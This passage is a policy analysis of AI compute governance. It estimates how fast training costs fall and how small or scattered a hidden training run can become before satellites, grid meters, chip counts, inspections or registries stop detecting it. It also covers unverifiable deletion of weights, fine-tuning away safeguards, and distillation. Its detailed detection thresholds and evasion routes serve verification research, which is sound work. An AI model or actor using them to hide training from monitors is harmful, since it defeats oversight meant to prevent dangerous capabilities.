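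If training efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, should be about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI points out that the two models don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Something other than a steady supply of new ideas must account for much of the gain.

The 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which improvements account for that gain. The researchers removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time, a procedure called ablation, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. All of them together, including the change of basic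 design, reduced it by 7.9x, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7x. Adding generous figures from other studies for untested improvements, such as better data, brought the total to about 76x, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than the gain implied by the 2024 estimate.

Their explanation is that some improvements help more when a developer uses more compute. They therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). Training with the new method on C/f(C) FLOP gives the same result as training with the old method on C FLOP. An improvement is scale-independent if f(C) is the same at every C, which means it helps all developers equally, and scale-dependent if f(C) grows with C, which means it helps large developers most.

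They tested this by training LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM was a standard design for language models until about 2017. The Transformer replaced it and underlies nearly all of today's models. As compute C rises, the part of a model's prediction error that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the Transformer. Setting the two errors equal shows that the gain, f(C), grows roughly as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage, which was about 8x to 29x in the experiments and, by extrapolation, about 77x at the compute levels of 2017.

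At 2023 levels of compute, about 1.3 x 10^22 FLOP, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer gave a 352x gain. The other scale-dependent improvement they identified, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, gave 3.7x. Scale-independent improvements gave another 2.6x. Together, these multiply to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year, which is within a factor of seven of the 22,000x they set out to explain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain depended on scale. At only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same years might have been just 20x, which is less than the gain from a decade of improvement in chips.

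If this is right, small developers have been saving perhaps 1.3x a year from better methods, while large ones have been saving 2.1x. It also means that the cost of any particular ability should fall more slowly over time, because the methods that made it cheaper lose some of their advantage as the compute it needs shrinks. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would hold up better than you would expect from the usual 3x figure.

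Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are uncertain. Their largest experiments used around 10^17 FLOP, so they had to extrapolate across about five powers of ten. Even when the curves are pinned to the experimental results, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360x to between 485x and 35,860x. The LSTM might also do better with more careful tuning. The finding might not hold under different conditions, either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to enormous runs because they were planning enormous runs. Under a long-term limit on compute, they might look for methods that make the most of small runs.

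More importantly, scale dependence may not keep small developers out, because the "small" training runs in these experiments are very small. The limits in the laws and treaty proposals described earlier run from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, and the Transformer already has nearly all of its measured advantage at the bottom of that range. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP would miss out only on methods that start to help at even larger scales.

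The catch-up data also suggest that savings aren't limited to large developers. The 50-fold fall in required compute that Mertens and colleagues found, from about 10^23 FLOP to less than 3 x 10^21, took at most a little over two years. That is a rate of about 6x a year or more. With small developers included, the same arithmetic gives about 60x a year, which matches MIRI's upper figure. Neither of the two big scale-dependent changes can explain this, because practically everyone was already using Transformers by 2023 and the better balance between model size and data had been public knowledge since 2022. The savings since then must have come largely from things that Gundlach and colleagues left out or didn't test in their experiments, such as better data, later stages of training and learning from stronger models.

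In Patel and Han's experiment, small models trained with public recipes and public text improved by only 1.57x a year. They did not go through the later stages of training or use synthetic data from a stronger model. Scale and the choice of tests explain some of the difference between that rate and 16x or 60x, but learning from existing models probably explains a good part of it. A small developer can apparently cut its training costs very quickly if it has good models to learn from, and perhaps quite slowly if it doesn't. This is a guess from two studies that measured different things, and nobody has run the experiment that would settle it.

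### Where the estimates lead

Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The table shows how much compute an equally able model would take to train later, at each of the main rates.

| Yearly fall | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 x 10^25 | 3.7 x 10^24 | 4.1 x 10^23 |
| 16x | 6.3 x 10^24 | 2.4 x 10^22 | 9.5 x 10^19 |
| 60x | 1.7 x 10^24 | 4.6 x 10^20 | 1.3 x 10^17 |

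The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 20 after one year and about three million after five, so the last column is close to useless as a forecast. Its bottom entry implies that a single H100 could train one of today's most advanced models in under six minutes, which is not credible.

Extrapolating far ahead is unreliable for several reasons. MIRI's rates come from about two years of data, and each trend line is based on a handful of models. Many of the savings are also one-off. A developer that has already cleaned up its data can't get the same benefit by cleaning it again, and Patel and Han note that most of the data improvements they studied were better selections from one finite stock of web pages. Scale dependence would also slow the fall. Acquiring an advanced model's knowledge presumably takes some minimum amount of computing too, though nobody knows how much.

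The fall could also speed up, because AI systems now do some of the research. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how efficiently AI models use compute when they run machine-learning experiments, compared with human experts. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.30, better than the experts. Strong models were still worse than people at judging whether a result was more than chance. Tadepalli modelled whether such research could keep speeding itself up without extra chips, and it did in 49% of simulations. The biggest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, which all these studies try to estimate.

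The first column is usable for planning, and the middle one is usable with care. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a ban on runs above 10^25 FLOP that comfortably covers a certain model today would miss an equally able one within about three years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, takes the range to be 3x to 60x and points out that lowering the threshold helps only while the run still needs a cluster large enough for someone to monitor. How small a cluster can be before it escapes notice is a separate question. Barnett also classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

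### Cheaper to match, more expensive to lead

The cost of building the best model keeps rising, even as the cost of matching any given model falls. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 x 10^26 FLOP, though developers may well have used more for newer models without disclosing it. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023. Total spending has grown even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

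The largest training runs can keep growing even as a given ability takes less compute to reach, because developers use the savings to make the next model better. If the largest runs keep growing 5x a year and the compute needed for a given ability falls by only 3x a year, then in three years the largest run will use 125 times as much compute as today's largest, and matching today's best model will take one twenty-seventh of the compute it originally took.

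Whether monitoring keeps up therefore depends on what it is meant to prevent. If the aim is to stop one country from pulling far ahead of the others, inspectors need to watch the largest runs, which are becoming bigger and easier to see. This should stay true as long as compute explains most of the lead, as Mertens and colleagues found it does. But some abilities are dangerous at a fixed level. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon will be about as dangerous in five years, even if much better models exist, unless defences improve. In Epoch AI's review, Ho worries that soon after the best models reach that level, novices will have enough compute to train such a model themselves.

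## How small or scattered can training become before outsiders cannot find it?

As a given ability takes less compute to reach, the facility needed to train it shrinks, until it looks like any other building. The smallest site that can be found depends on who is looking. A foreign state using satellites can probably find an undisguised site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts (MW) of power. A government that can read the electricity meters in its own country might find one with 16 chips. States that want to monitor a rival usually have satellites but cannot read the rival's electricity meters.

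### Three tasks for a monitoring system

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten divide monitoring into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips into monitored sites, and finding undeclared chips. For each task, they look for the facility size or compute threshold below which the available methods stop working. They conclude that only the methods for finding undeclared chips stop working as thresholds fall.

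Keeping monitored chips within the rules becomes more expensive as thresholds fall, because more owners can break the rules. But it doesn't become harder at any one site, because inspectors, cameras and meters already monitor the chips there, whether a forbidden run needs 29,000 of them or 290. If inspectors can't work out what a site is doing, they can cut off its power.

A power meter outside the racks may be able to tell training from inference. During training, chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so a site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm that inference lacks. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this in simulation, using a meter outside the operator's control. From five minutes of readings, the meter detected at least 96% of the training runs that operators did not try to hide, with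 a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the best evasion tested, it still detected at least 87% of runs from a full day of readings, and in small experiments the evasion roughly doubled to quadrupled the compute the operator needed. The evidence so far is entirely simulated, so these results may not hold in a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

Tracking new chips stays feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, and in the worst case governments could halt production at a handful of plants. A secret chip factory would become more practical if simpler chips were enough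 for a dangerous model. But it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so searches for data centres would fail before searches for factories did.

Smaller training sites are harder for outsiders to find because they give off weaker signals and more harmless buildings resemble them.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more convincing about this last task than about the other two. They assume that close monitoring of known chips and factories would be technically sufficient, and they set aside the legal, commercial and political obstacles to it. They also leave out consumer graphics cards. The tasks also depend on each other. With perfect tracking, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, but if some new chips escaped tracking, they would have to keep searching.

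### What satellites can see

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat makes a data centre recognisable from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres but has cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out. Smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as ordinary businesses. The table gives the comparison from *How to Catch a GPU*.

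| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Sites with similar power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
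| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, found on 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, among millions of mid-size businesses |

The data-centre counts come from a 2023 estimate that was probably too low even then. The power figures are also rough. Epoch AI finds that a whole site draws about twice the rated power of its chips, or about 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per H100, so a 10 MW site might hold only 7,000 of them. If satellites can find any site above 10 MW, the amount of computing they can miss grows a little with each generation of chips, because newer chips do more computing with the same power.

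The main evidence for the 10 MW limit is a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are very few to base a limit on, and the sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it is unclear where in that range detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

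Outsiders who find a data centre must also work out whether it is an AI data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellite images are unlikely to show this. Infrared images can at least help show that a data centre is in use, because constant computing and cooling may keep the building within a narrow range of temperatures all day. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be near the site, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

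In practice, outside researchers miss sites well above 10 MW, even when the operators may not be trying to hide them. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to map the largest AI data centres, and the ones it had identified held only about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. It was looking for big sites and could have found more. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

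Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner who tried could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. A 10^26 FLOP run on 29,000 H100s falls inside that range. Even at today's costs, a government could not be sure from satellites alone that its rival had no secret run of that size.

### What electricity meters can see

Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that electricity data can reveal small sites, because a steady load of 100 kW is common among businesses with refrigeration or night shifts. Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) reaches a much more hopeful conclusion by looking at the pattern of electricity use as well as the amount.

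Parshall considers a site with 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the strictest treaty proposal would leave unregistered. With cooling, it draws about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses close in the evening, so their average use is about half their peak. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six typically averaged more than 90% of their peak.

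About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States draw more than 25 kW on average. If the share with such flat demand were the same as among the 796 buildings sampled, a regulator would have about 7,000 to examine more closely, which is a lot of work but not unreasonable. The sample was not representative, but in a more representative computer model of American buildings, almost none had demand that flat.

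Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kW each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who averaged only 3.8 kW.

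Parshall considers only power from the public grid, and the findings depend on trustworthy grid data. A government searching its own territory for an unlicensed developer would have such data, but a government checking on a rival would have to rely on figures from the rival's utilities. The study therefore greatly improves the prospects for policing private companies at home but does much less for monitoring between states, where the satellite limit of about 10 MW is still the better guide.

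### Counting chips instead of buildings

A monitor can account for as many of the world's AI chips as possible instead of searching for buildings. The number left unaccounted for is the most that anyone could be hiding.

By Epoch AI's count, the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and public information is enough to trace 15.7 million of them (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, unidentified owners in China hold 1.12 million, and smaller companies and unknown buyers hold the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify most of these owners and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is still a very loose limit, because if each of those chips matched an H100 and someone gathered them all, they could complete about 35 training runs of 10^26 FLOP every 100 days.

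The count is also too imprecise to reveal a missing cluster. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and outside analysts, and it records who owns the chips rather than who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates the chips that Google designs itself at 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The uncertainty about this one company exceeds the million chips that might remain untraced.

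An agreement could improve the count considerably, because governments could require manufacturers and buyers to open their sales records. Most of the work would involve only a few companies, since five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. Customs records would help too. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for countries that import far more chips than their declared data centres need. Data centres also contain many other specialised parts, whose suppliers could help reveal hidden sites, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025).

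Smuggling makes the count less reliable. In the latest US case (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 8 December 2026), prosecutors accuse a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring with other businessmen to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China on behalf of the company Megaspeed (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the alleged scheme used front companies to disguise the orders, and that US inspectors saw replica servers after the real ones had left. Some of the alleged buyers had ties to the Chinese military.

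These are allegations, and one of the three defendants is still awaiting trial. But if they are true, inspectors would have to check that the chips inside servers are real and working, not just count the servers. Losing even a small share of chips would also matter. If one in a thousand of the world's 20.2 million chips went missing, and each matched an H100, the missing chips could complete about seven training runs of 10^25 FLOP every 100 days. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability by a factor of ten, the same chips could complete about 70 runs of equal ability in that time.

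### How soon a run fits into an ordinary building

The measured falls in training compute, from 3x to 60x a year, can be turned into a date at which each method of detection stops working. If a run needs N₀ chips today, and the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years until it needs only N chips is

t = ln(N₀ / N) / ln(r)

A 10^26 FLOP training run lasting 100 days needs about 29,000 H100s (N₀). The table shows how many years pass before an equally capable model can be trained on fewer chips than each of the sizes discussed above.

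| Chips needed fall below | At 3x a year | At 16x a year | At 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 H100s | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 100 H100s | 5.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 16 H100s | 6.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The calculation assumes that the run always takes 100 days, each H100 runs at a constant speed, all the chips are in one place and the rate of decline stays constant. The last assumption is the weakest, particularly for the fast rates. The other assumptions matter less. If the developer were willing to wait 200 days, the run would need half as many chips, which at 3x a year would make every date about seven and a half months earlier. If the ability needs 5 x 10^26 FLOP today, as much as the largest known run, every date is about a year and a half later at 3x and five months later at 60x.

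Even at the slowest rate in the table, the number of chips needed falls below what satellites can detect after about a year. A government that wanted to stop anyone from secretly developing a 10^26-level ability would then have to depend on meters, chip records and informants.

Chips that securely count their own operations might come too late to help. They don't yet exist, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to put enough of them into use, or five and a half to eight years in total. By then, if the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take fewer than 70 H100s. The new chips would still report their operations, however few of them a run used, but there would also be millions of older chips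 that didn't.

### Training across many sites

The chips used to train a model can be spread across several buildings. Developers have traditionally kept them together because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data during training. Each group of chips processes part of a batch of training data and works out how the model's weights should change. All the groups then combine their changes before starting on the next batch.

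Special cables make data exchange between chips fast within a data centre, but a home internet connection would be far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days. The model needed about 235,000 exchanges, so training would take some 5,000 years.

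Researchers have since found ways for sites to communicate much less. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site can train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results, with only a small loss of quality. Sites can also compress what they send. The main drawback is that the copies drift apart, and this gets worse as more sites join. Epoch AI estimates that training across eight sites takes about 1.5 times as much compute as training at one, and extrapolates to about 6 times as much for 10,000 sites.

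The largest public demonstration of scattered training so far is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants contributed in total, with an average of about 17 in each round. They trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took roughly 5 x 10^23 FLOP. Compression cut the data they exchanged by a factor of more than 146, and the chips spent about 94.5% of their time computing rather than waiting.

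Covenant-72B performs about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Llama 2 scored 65.6%, but Llama 2 did better on some tests of common sense. The comparison is imperfect because the two models learned from different data and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Still, the result is good evidence that slow connections no longer prevent training at this scale. The run was about a two-hundredth of California's threshold and far smaller than those most laws cover, but the strictest treaty proposal would have required monitoring it.

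Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish between a single organisation that spreads a training run across its own data centres and a community that pools its chips with nobody in charge. The first kind of run, such as OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5 across several data centres, has an owner whom a government can question or fine, and each site may be large enough for outsiders to detect. A community run may have no one whom a government can order to stop it, and if some participants leave, others can replace them.

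Kryś and colleagues emphasise that neither kind of run reduces the total computing needed, so they expect export controls on chips to remain useful. For the same reason, scattering the chips weakens methods that look for large buildings much more than methods that count chips.

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20x a year, compared with 5x a year for the most advanced models. They were still about 1,000 times smaller than those models' runs in late 2025. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI considers this unlikely within the decade because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. It compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, which at its peak had enough computing power for a run of about 2 x 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.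 The equipment behind Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 x 10^27 FLOP. Volunteers might well reach Folding@home's level, but reaching Bitcoin's would take an equally strong financial incentive.

A monitor worried about one particular ability needs to know when volunteer runs could produce it, not when they could match the largest runs. If a model with that ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, it needs about 200 times the compute used for Covenant-72B. If volunteer runs kept growing 20x a year and the compute needed for that ability fell by 3x a year, the gap would close in about 16 months. If volunteer runs stopped growing, the falling compute requirement alone would close it in just under five years. Both estimates ignore the efficiency lost by scattering the chips, which would lengthen them somewhat. Epoch AI also expects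 these projects to limit the reach of regulation, at least where it depends on training taking place in large data centres.

### What could still reveal a scattered run

Volunteer projects such as Covenant-72B operate in public, but a developer could scatter a run to avoid the rules. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation that a well-funded developer could exceed every threshold now in law or proposed while keeping each site below the proposed registration limits. The simulation extrapolates far beyond published experiments, and Rahman, who works at MIRI, considers the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. Rahman concludes that monitors should look less for buildings and more for the chips, money and people that such a run would need.

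Laws and treaty proposals have usually measured a cluster by its computing power alone. Rahman recommends that owners also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A site normally has to hold a copy of the model in memory, so the rule would limit the size of model that unregistered sites could train. In the simulation, it raised the cost of a secret 10^25 FLOP run by about half and required about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. It would affect few ordinary users, because typical research computers are well below the limit. According to Parshall, MIRI's draft treaty now includes the rule.

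A chip registry would be more powerful, because a scattered run wastes some computing power and so needs more chips than a run in one place. Future chips could also help prove where they are. A trusted server would send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove the chip was nearby. If many chips stopped replying at once, the authorities would know something was wrong. Most chips now in use can't do this, and developers can combine old and new chips in one run, so the registry would take years to become reliable.

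Outsiders could also detect secret training by tracking spending. Even a modest run would require millions of dollars of equipment, and one near the frontier would require billions. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering. In the early 2010s, a bank's report of suspected money laundering exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Private developers would find it hard to conceal spending on this scale, but a government could buy chips through secret budgets.

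Scattering a run also means that more people know about it. Workers have to buy, install and repair the equipment at every site, and any of them could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. Three informants shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which settled the case for $415 million in 2016. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling, and Rahman would extend them to reports of secret training runs. But an engineer on a secret military project would face much greater risks than a banker, and might be unable to collect a foreign government's reward.

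Rahman rates reward schemes as highly effective against private developers but weak against states. Rahman rates chip registries high against private developers and medium against states, and internet traffic monitoring very low against both.

Inspectors could also visit buildings at random, and finding one site could expose the rest. Parshall calculated how many visits the United States would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. A 10^26 FLOP run spread over many small sites would require about 2,600 visits a year, and a 10^25 FLOP run about 24,000, because the smaller run would use fewer sites. America's workplace-safety inspectors already make about 30,000 visits a year, so a government could manage this at home, but it is hard to imagine rival states inspecting each other this often. The United States and Russia conducted 18 short-notice inspections a year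 of each other's nuclear sites, and both sides already knew where those sites were.

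## What can be monitored once a model exists and is cheap to copy and run?

A hidden training run is hard to find, and the resulting model is much harder to find. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open-weight models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte. They fit on a portable drive, and a home connection uploading 60 megabits per second could send them abroad in about 37 hours.

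An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a one-terabyte model. The strictest treaty proposal doesn't require clusters of up to 16 H100s to be registered, and Rahman's recommended memory limit starts at the same size. Both rules are designed to detect training, and neither would detect someone running a finished one-terabyte model on 13 H100s.

A larger model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even at half a byte per weight, it would need 18 H100s to hold them. Developers rarely disclose the size of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service or its partners. But even a ten-terabyte model would fit on 125 H100s, compared with the 29,000 needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run.

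### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

If two states agreed that a model was too dangerous to keep, its owner could delete it but couldn't prove to the other side that no copy was left. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Part of the difficulty is that ordinary training produces many copies of the weights. Many groups of chips hold them, and developers save snapshots throughout the run. An engineer could have taken any of these copies before inspectors arrived. Even tamper-proof logs wouldn't rule out a hidden copy, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct weights from physical traces, such as a chip's power use. This would be much easier for a developer with the chips in its own building than for a foreign spy.

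Arms inspectors can watch a state cut up a missile and roughly estimate how many its factories could have built. Harack and colleagues recommend the same kind of accounting for chips. It doesn't work for model files, because copying one uses up nothing an inspector could count.

Barnett concludes that once a developer has trained such a model, other states would need to monitor what the developer runs and watch for leaks, and that even this monitoring might start too late. This conclusion supports MIRI's position that dangerous models should not be trained at all, but the technical point about deletion is valid whether or not one favors a halt.

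### The falling cost of running a model

The amount of computing needed to get a given quality of answer is also falling. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast from the prices that companies charge. They multiplied the number of tokens a model used on a test by the price per token, which gives the cost of taking the whole test. They then fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t

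where t is time and β₂ measures how fast the price of a fixed score changes. The main estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of a given score on tests of science and mathematics fell by 5x to 10x a year.

Some of that came from competition and cheaper hardware. To isolate the effect of better methods, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so markups stay low. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about 3x a year from better methods.

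Rates of decline vary widely around the average. The price of reaching the highest band of scores on one science test fell 31x a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7x. Epoch AI had earlier found falls of roughly 10x to 1,000x a year, depending on the level of performance. That analysis used the price per token, and recent models often write many more tokens while they reason, so a low price per token doesn't always mean a low price per answer.

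The 3x figure is the most useful for monitoring because price cuts don't change how many chips a job needs. The smallest site that satellites can reliably find has about 10,000 H100s. A job that needs that many today would need about 370 in three years.

People also spend the savings on more ambitious work. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of testing a typical new model had stayed flat or risen, because newer models are larger and reason for longer.

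No proposed registry would cover a single gaming graphics card, yet one card can run models that are not far behind the best. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. This is still its latest measurement of the gap. Epoch AI warns that the lag may be longer in real use because developers often tune small models to well-known tests.

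### Cheap ways to make another model

Someone who wants a capable model can also start from an existing one. A short round of fine-tuning can add a skill or remove safeguards, such as the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

Fine-tuning requires the weights, but distillation needs only a strong model's answers to many questions, which a weaker model then learns to reproduce. The answers are most useful if they include the strong model's step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate method that companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over developers who distill a competitor's model without permission.

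In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies, including those three, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and gave counts for five of them.

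| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Training on that much data would take few chips. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each weight in use. If the 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, and the weaker model used 30 billion weights per token, one pass through them would take about 5 x 10^22 FLOP. A cluster of 160 H100s could finish that in ten days, and the total is below even the EU's guideline of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose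 model.

The weaker model has to be fairly capable before it can learn much this way, so somebody must already have paid for a large training run. That needn't be the same developer, who could start from an open-weight model.

### What the accused companies and governments reply

In July 2026, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying*, 2026). Researchers replied that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's output (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says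 Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

The Chinese Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), saying that they lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to have been made by copying them.

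Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered an earlier accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, written for the state-run Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese company SenseTime, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic has since accused SenseTime too.

Anthropic's logs are fairly good evidence that the traffic existed, although Anthropic competes with the accused companies and has lobbied for export controls on chips. The logs are much weaker evidence of how much the traffic improved anyone's model. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask that question before they restrict anything. Anthropic's September account also gives little support to Kratsios's claim about Fable. Anthropic reported that nearly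 all the customer requests Moonshot passed to Claude went to the older Opus models.

Unlike secret training, distillation of a closed model passes through the computers of the company being copied, so that company can look for suspicious patterns without any inspector visiting a data centre. But Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Blocking questions on dangerous subjects wouldn't be enough either, since Anthropic's experiments found that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects.

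If the model being copied has open weights, the developer can run it privately and nobody else sees the traffic at all.

### Models that anyone can download

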